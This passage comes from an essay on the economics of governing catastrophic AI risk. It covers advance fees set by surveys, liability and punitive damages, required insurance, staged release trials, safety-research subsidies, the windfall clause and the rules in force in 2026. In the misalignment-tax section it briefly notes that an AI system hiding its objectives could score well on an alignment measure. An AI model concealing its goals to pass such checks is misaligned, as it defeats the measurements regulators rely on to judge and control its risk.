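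The government couldn't collect this tax after an extinction, so it has to charge it in advance, based on an estimate of the odds. An error in that estimate matters only if it changes the investor's decision. If the true probability is one in a million, a regulator who guesses one in 10 million still charges $8 billion, which is easily enough to stop the project. A regulator who guesses one in a billion charges $80 million, and the project goes ahead. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so an error that large is quite possible.

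*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to produce the estimate. Developers would pay a fee for every training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would decide how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the odds in a regular survey. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. People tend to expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of a bonus, as long as most other people are honest too.

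Developers would still have a reason to play down the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Each developer might then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees, but independent experts would make up most of the sample. The more basic weakness is that honest experts can be badly wrong about an event that has never happened.

The fee also has to reflect more than an AI system's size, because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Carbon is easier to tax because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage. American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity according to each plant's maximum output, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to be careful about anything else.

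*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax that would distinguish between them:

T = R·M

Here R is the revenue an AI system earns and M is its misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tax would be zero for a perfectly aligned system and would rise to all of the revenue for a completely misaligned one. But nobody can measure M reliably, and a system that hid its objectives might get an excellent score. If a laboratory used a system only internally, there would be no revenue to tax, however dangerous the system was. Even for a system on sale, the revenue might be tiny compared with the harm.

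### Testing and waiting

A regulator with sound estimates could still fail if developers disagreed with those estimates. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society by an amount the regulator can't observe.

For example, suppose an AI might do $100 billion of harm, and the regulator thinks the probability is 1% while the developer thinks it is 0.1%. If the developer has to pay for any harm after it happens, it expects to pay $100 million, while the regulator expects $1 billion of damage. Multiplying the charge by ten would correct this, but the regulator would have to know the developer's estimate to choose the multiple. A fee paid in advance avoids this error. In the model, however, the developer also decides whether to try the AI on a few users first, and its private beliefs affect that decision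 too. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes fail whether the government bases them on expected or actual harm. They contrast this with a model by the economist Joshua Gans, which leaves out such private disagreements and in which a tax set in advance does achieve the best outcome.

Their alternative is permission in two stages. The regulator either allows a full release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, and then uses the results to approve the AI or withdraw it. The chance that a trial on μ users reveals anything is

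(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result, and α is below 1. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a trial on 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative. If α is 0.1, the chance is 63%. Anthropic ran something like such a trial voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model.

Trials suit the harms in the model, such as fraud and political polarisation, which grow with the number of users. But an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory before the public had used the system, and no regulator could reverse it afterwards. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether to give permission before training or internal use, when they would have much less evidence.

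A regulator can also learn by waiting. Suppose that an AI would bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 4% chance of doing $2 trillion of harm. Releasing it now would be worth $20 billion on average. If a year's delay reduced the benefits by 5% and revealed whether the AI was dangerous, waiting would be worth about $91 billion. If the year revealed nothing, the delay would only lose that 5%.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology can cause a disaster, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first. If the damage from misuse grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Firms that ignore some of the damage adopt too quickly. Taxing every industry at the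 same rate helps but usually isn't enough, because the best pace of adoption differs between industries.

Their result depends on people learning about the harm whether or not anyone uses the technology. In another of Gans's models, which Guerreiro and colleagues also summarise, people learn about the harm by using the AI, which can justify faster adoption if they can reverse the adoption later. This argument is reasonable for AI that reads medical scans but weak for a system that might cause an intelligence explosion, because people might learn about the harm too late to act.

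### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under liability, a court can wait to act until something has gone wrong. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if nobody in government knows what that precaution is.

Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. A firm worth $1 trillion that does $100 trillion of harm can pay at most 1% of it. A precaution that cut the chance of that disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society but would save the firm at most $1 billion in expected damages. Limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than their shares, however rich they are. Liability couldn't be enforced at all after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or be sued.

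In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts charge for such risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk too large for anyone to compensate. He would combine these with strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. Victims in the United States now generally have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the AI doesn't count as one, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, so they could extend it to AI without new legislation.

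In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a system that does limited harm but could have done far worse. The odds that it would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were 1 in 1,000,000. If each life is worth $10 million, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion, so the firm would owe $81 billion on top of the victims' compensation.

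That sum is enough only if a system this dangerous is certain to cause a smaller accident first. Otherwise, to make the firm expect to pay for the whole risk, the punitive damages have to be

D = E / w

where E is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, and w is the chance of an accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. With an E of $81 billion and a w of 10%, the damages are $810 billion. If w is 1%, they are $8.1 trillion, which the firm in Shavell's example couldn't pay. The judgment-proof problem therefore returns when warnings are rare. Replying to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme wouldn't work very well if the people running the laboratories expected few warnings.

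Firms might also learn to prevent the accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the danger of a catastrophe. Weil proposes making damages depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced that danger. This seems right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

Trout raises further objections. Punishing a firm for harm that never happened would be unprecedented and might violate the American Constitution's guarantee of due process. Suitable accidents may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely. Firms might then decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Weil told AXRP that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because firms respond to what they expect to pay. He thinks detailed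 regulation is even harder, since the regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it.

Robin Hanson has proposed a similar scheme, which he calls "foom liability", with a formula to limit the jury's discretion. The court would go through a checklist of ways in which an AI could kill everyone, and damages would rise exponentially with the number of items that applied. If each item doubled the damages, three items would multiply them by eight. Weil considers the formula arbitrary, partly because it weights every item equally, and partly because some items, such as whether an AI is self-improving, may not have a yes-or-no answer.

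Courts may also be too slow. They can't announce a policy before a case reaches them, and an intelligence explosion could be over before the first appeal, so Weil thinks legislatures should set the rules in advance. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, seeing it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to them.

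### Required insurance

Insurance can increase what victims recover, and it gives another company a reason to check the developer's work. In one version, a regulator would estimate how much harm a new system could do, and the developer could release it only after buying that much cover. An overoptimistic founder would then have to persuade an insurer that loses money if it underestimates the risk.

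But Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies seem to be capped at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. In a $100 trillion disaster, that would let victims recover another 0.01% of their losses. The fair premium for extinction is zero, because the insurer would never have to pay. An insurer would care about the risk of extinction only if it had to cover punitive damages after a smaller accident, and some American states don't allow insurance against those.

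Insurance can also make firms careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. In some industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or made only superficial checks. For AI, he recommends requiring developers to insure only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because they would all pay for any developer's accident. Trout would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it owned alone. He has an interest in the outcome because he works for a company that underwrites AI risk, although he says the company didn't fund this research.

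Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a model for AI. He recommends making AI developers solely liable for catastrophic accidents, without proof of negligence, and requiring them to insure. Their liability would be limited, as it is for nuclear operators. The limit makes insurance possible, but developers would not factor in harm above it, which makes up most of the wedge in the worked example.

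Insurance can't replace liability either, because a liability policy pays only what the firm would otherwise owe. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, which suggests that insurers find even ordinary risks hard to price.

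### Two externalities, two instruments

A tax or a lawsuit can stop a dangerous project without making anyone fund a safe one. Suppose an investor can choose between a bond, a dangerous project that would earn $100 million more than the bond, and safety research that would earn $40 million less than the bond but be worth $500 million to other people. A tax of more than $100 million on the dangerous project would make the investor buy the bond instead, not fund the research. Society needs both the tax and a subsidy, because a subsidy of just over $40 million for the research would attract the investor only once the tax was in place.

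Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous reached a similar conclusion about climate change in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Their model has two market failures. Dirty production does harm that isn't included in its price, and researchers build on earlier discoveries, so dirty technology's head start keeps research on it more profitable. The best policy combines a tax on dirty production with a subsidy for clean research. A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be higher and would reduce today's output more than necessary. Delay does harm because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing. If clean technology can easily replace dirty technology, the government can eventually withdraw its support, because researchers will prefer clean technology once it has caught up.

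Something similar seems true of AI, where much money and talent already goes into making systems more capable. Weil, one of the strongest advocates of liability, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone can't solve the public-good problem in safety research.

The analogy fails in several places, however. A government can measure the carbon in a ton of coal, but it can't easily tell which AI projects are dangerous. Research that makes AI more obedient may help a careless laboratory sell its product, whereas solar research doesn't make coal plants more attractive. A government that sets its carbon tax too low can also raise it after seeing more of the damage, but it couldn't correct a mistake in AI policy after extinction.

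The subsidy might also have to be permanent. Cheap solar power can win customers without one, but a safer AI can do so only if buyers notice that it is safer and care. No buyer has much reason to pay for protection that eight billion other people would share.

If governments do subsidise safety research, they have to choose the projects. Under Trout's proposal, developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add money from the training fees. A project's total funding would be

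(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the developers' contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula rewards research that many firms can use, which is the kind each is most tempted to leave to the others. It also rewards a developer who secretly splits one contribution into several, so Trout wants safeguards against fraud and collusion. And developers might agree on research that lowers their fees or improves their products while neglecting evidence that they should stop.

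### Giving away part of the prize

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI firms promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. If a firm pledged half of its annual profits above $1 trillion and then made a $3 trillion profit in a year, it would donate $1 trillion. The expected cost of the promise is low early on, when no firm knows whether it will ever earn that much.

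Such a promise would spread the gains from a good outcome and make winning less valuable, which should weaken the business-stealing motive. The effect depends on who gets the money. In David Tan's model, an equal split between the rivals removes the reason to go first. Giving half the prize to the public instead only doubles how much an AGI must be worth before deploying it is worthwhile, to about $22 billion in the earlier example, so the rivals would still race for an AGI worth $50 billion.

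The clause also takes money from investors who fund the utopian path, which would worsen any underfunding of that path. It does nothing about extinction, and if money lost its value there would be no windfall to share. Firms also may not keep the promise. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' earnings before profits were large enough to test the cap.

### One country acting alone

In his chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Miller doubted that governments would succeed with any of this. He argued that restricting AI research would burden economically and militarily advanced countries so heavily that most would be wary of doing it. No institution can impose its will on the whole world, and governments had already failed to reach a binding agreement on greenhouse gases. He also thought they almost certainly couldn't stop small groups of programmers from working in secret. He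 put more hope in charities that might build a good AGI themselves, or at least make safe designs cheaper for firms to follow.

Miller's objection about secret programmers looks weaker now than it did in 2012, because leading laboratories need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. It could become stronger again if better software let a small group do the same work with much less computing power. Miller's other objections still apply. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest. A tax on local pollution at least protects the neighbours if the factory leaves, but driving away a dangerous AI project leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, or raises it if the new host is less careful.

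This is less of a problem for subsidies, because published safety research benefits the whole world whichever country pays for it. Other countries have a reason to let someone else pay, but not to drive the research away.

According to Emerj's *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation?*, Miller later said that governments should speed up investment if the singularity will be great, and that lowering taxes on business is one of the best ways to do it. If it will be awful, he said, they may need to slow technology down, which is much harder when other countries can carry on. For the time being, he favoured putting more money into AI safety.

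In the earlier example with a threshold of 90%, the ideal policy is a subsidy of $4 per dollar if an explosion has a 95% chance of going well, and a tax of $8 per dollar if the chance is 80%. A general cut in business taxes would encourage the dystopian project as much as the utopian one, as well as many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### The rules in December 2026

No government charges AI developers anything close to the external harm they are expected to cause. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting a serious price on misconduct. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

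That may be enough to make companies follow the rules, which require providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But a company that complies pays nothing for the risk that remains. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which resembles the second stage Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The law lacks their first stage, because a provider doesn't need approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

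*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists requirements in California, Colorado, Illinois and other US states. California's frontier AI law makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and explain how they use outside assessors. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, trivial for a company planning a training run that costs billions. Even so, disclosure and audits could supply evidence that a tax authority, court or insurer would need. The audits promised in the voluntary White House accord could also supply such evidence, if the companies carry them out.

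Most of the American tax proposals have purposes other than correcting these externalities. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. A tax on electricity might slow AI slightly by making computing more expensive, but it would apply equally to experiments on controlling AI and experiments on making it more dangerous.

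A levy to fund oversight and safety research looks more achievable than a tax equal to the harm. Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation, which provides a precedent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law would have to reserve the revenue for oversight and safety research, or Congress could spend it on something else.

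In 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the national standards institute, including up to $10 million for its centre that tests AI systems. A 1% levy on the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest that year would raise $7.25 billion, about four times what the main donors to AI safety expected to give. That is only a fortieth of Jones's 1% of GDP, but Congress could set the rate based on the cost of the research and oversight, without first agreeing on the odds of extinction.
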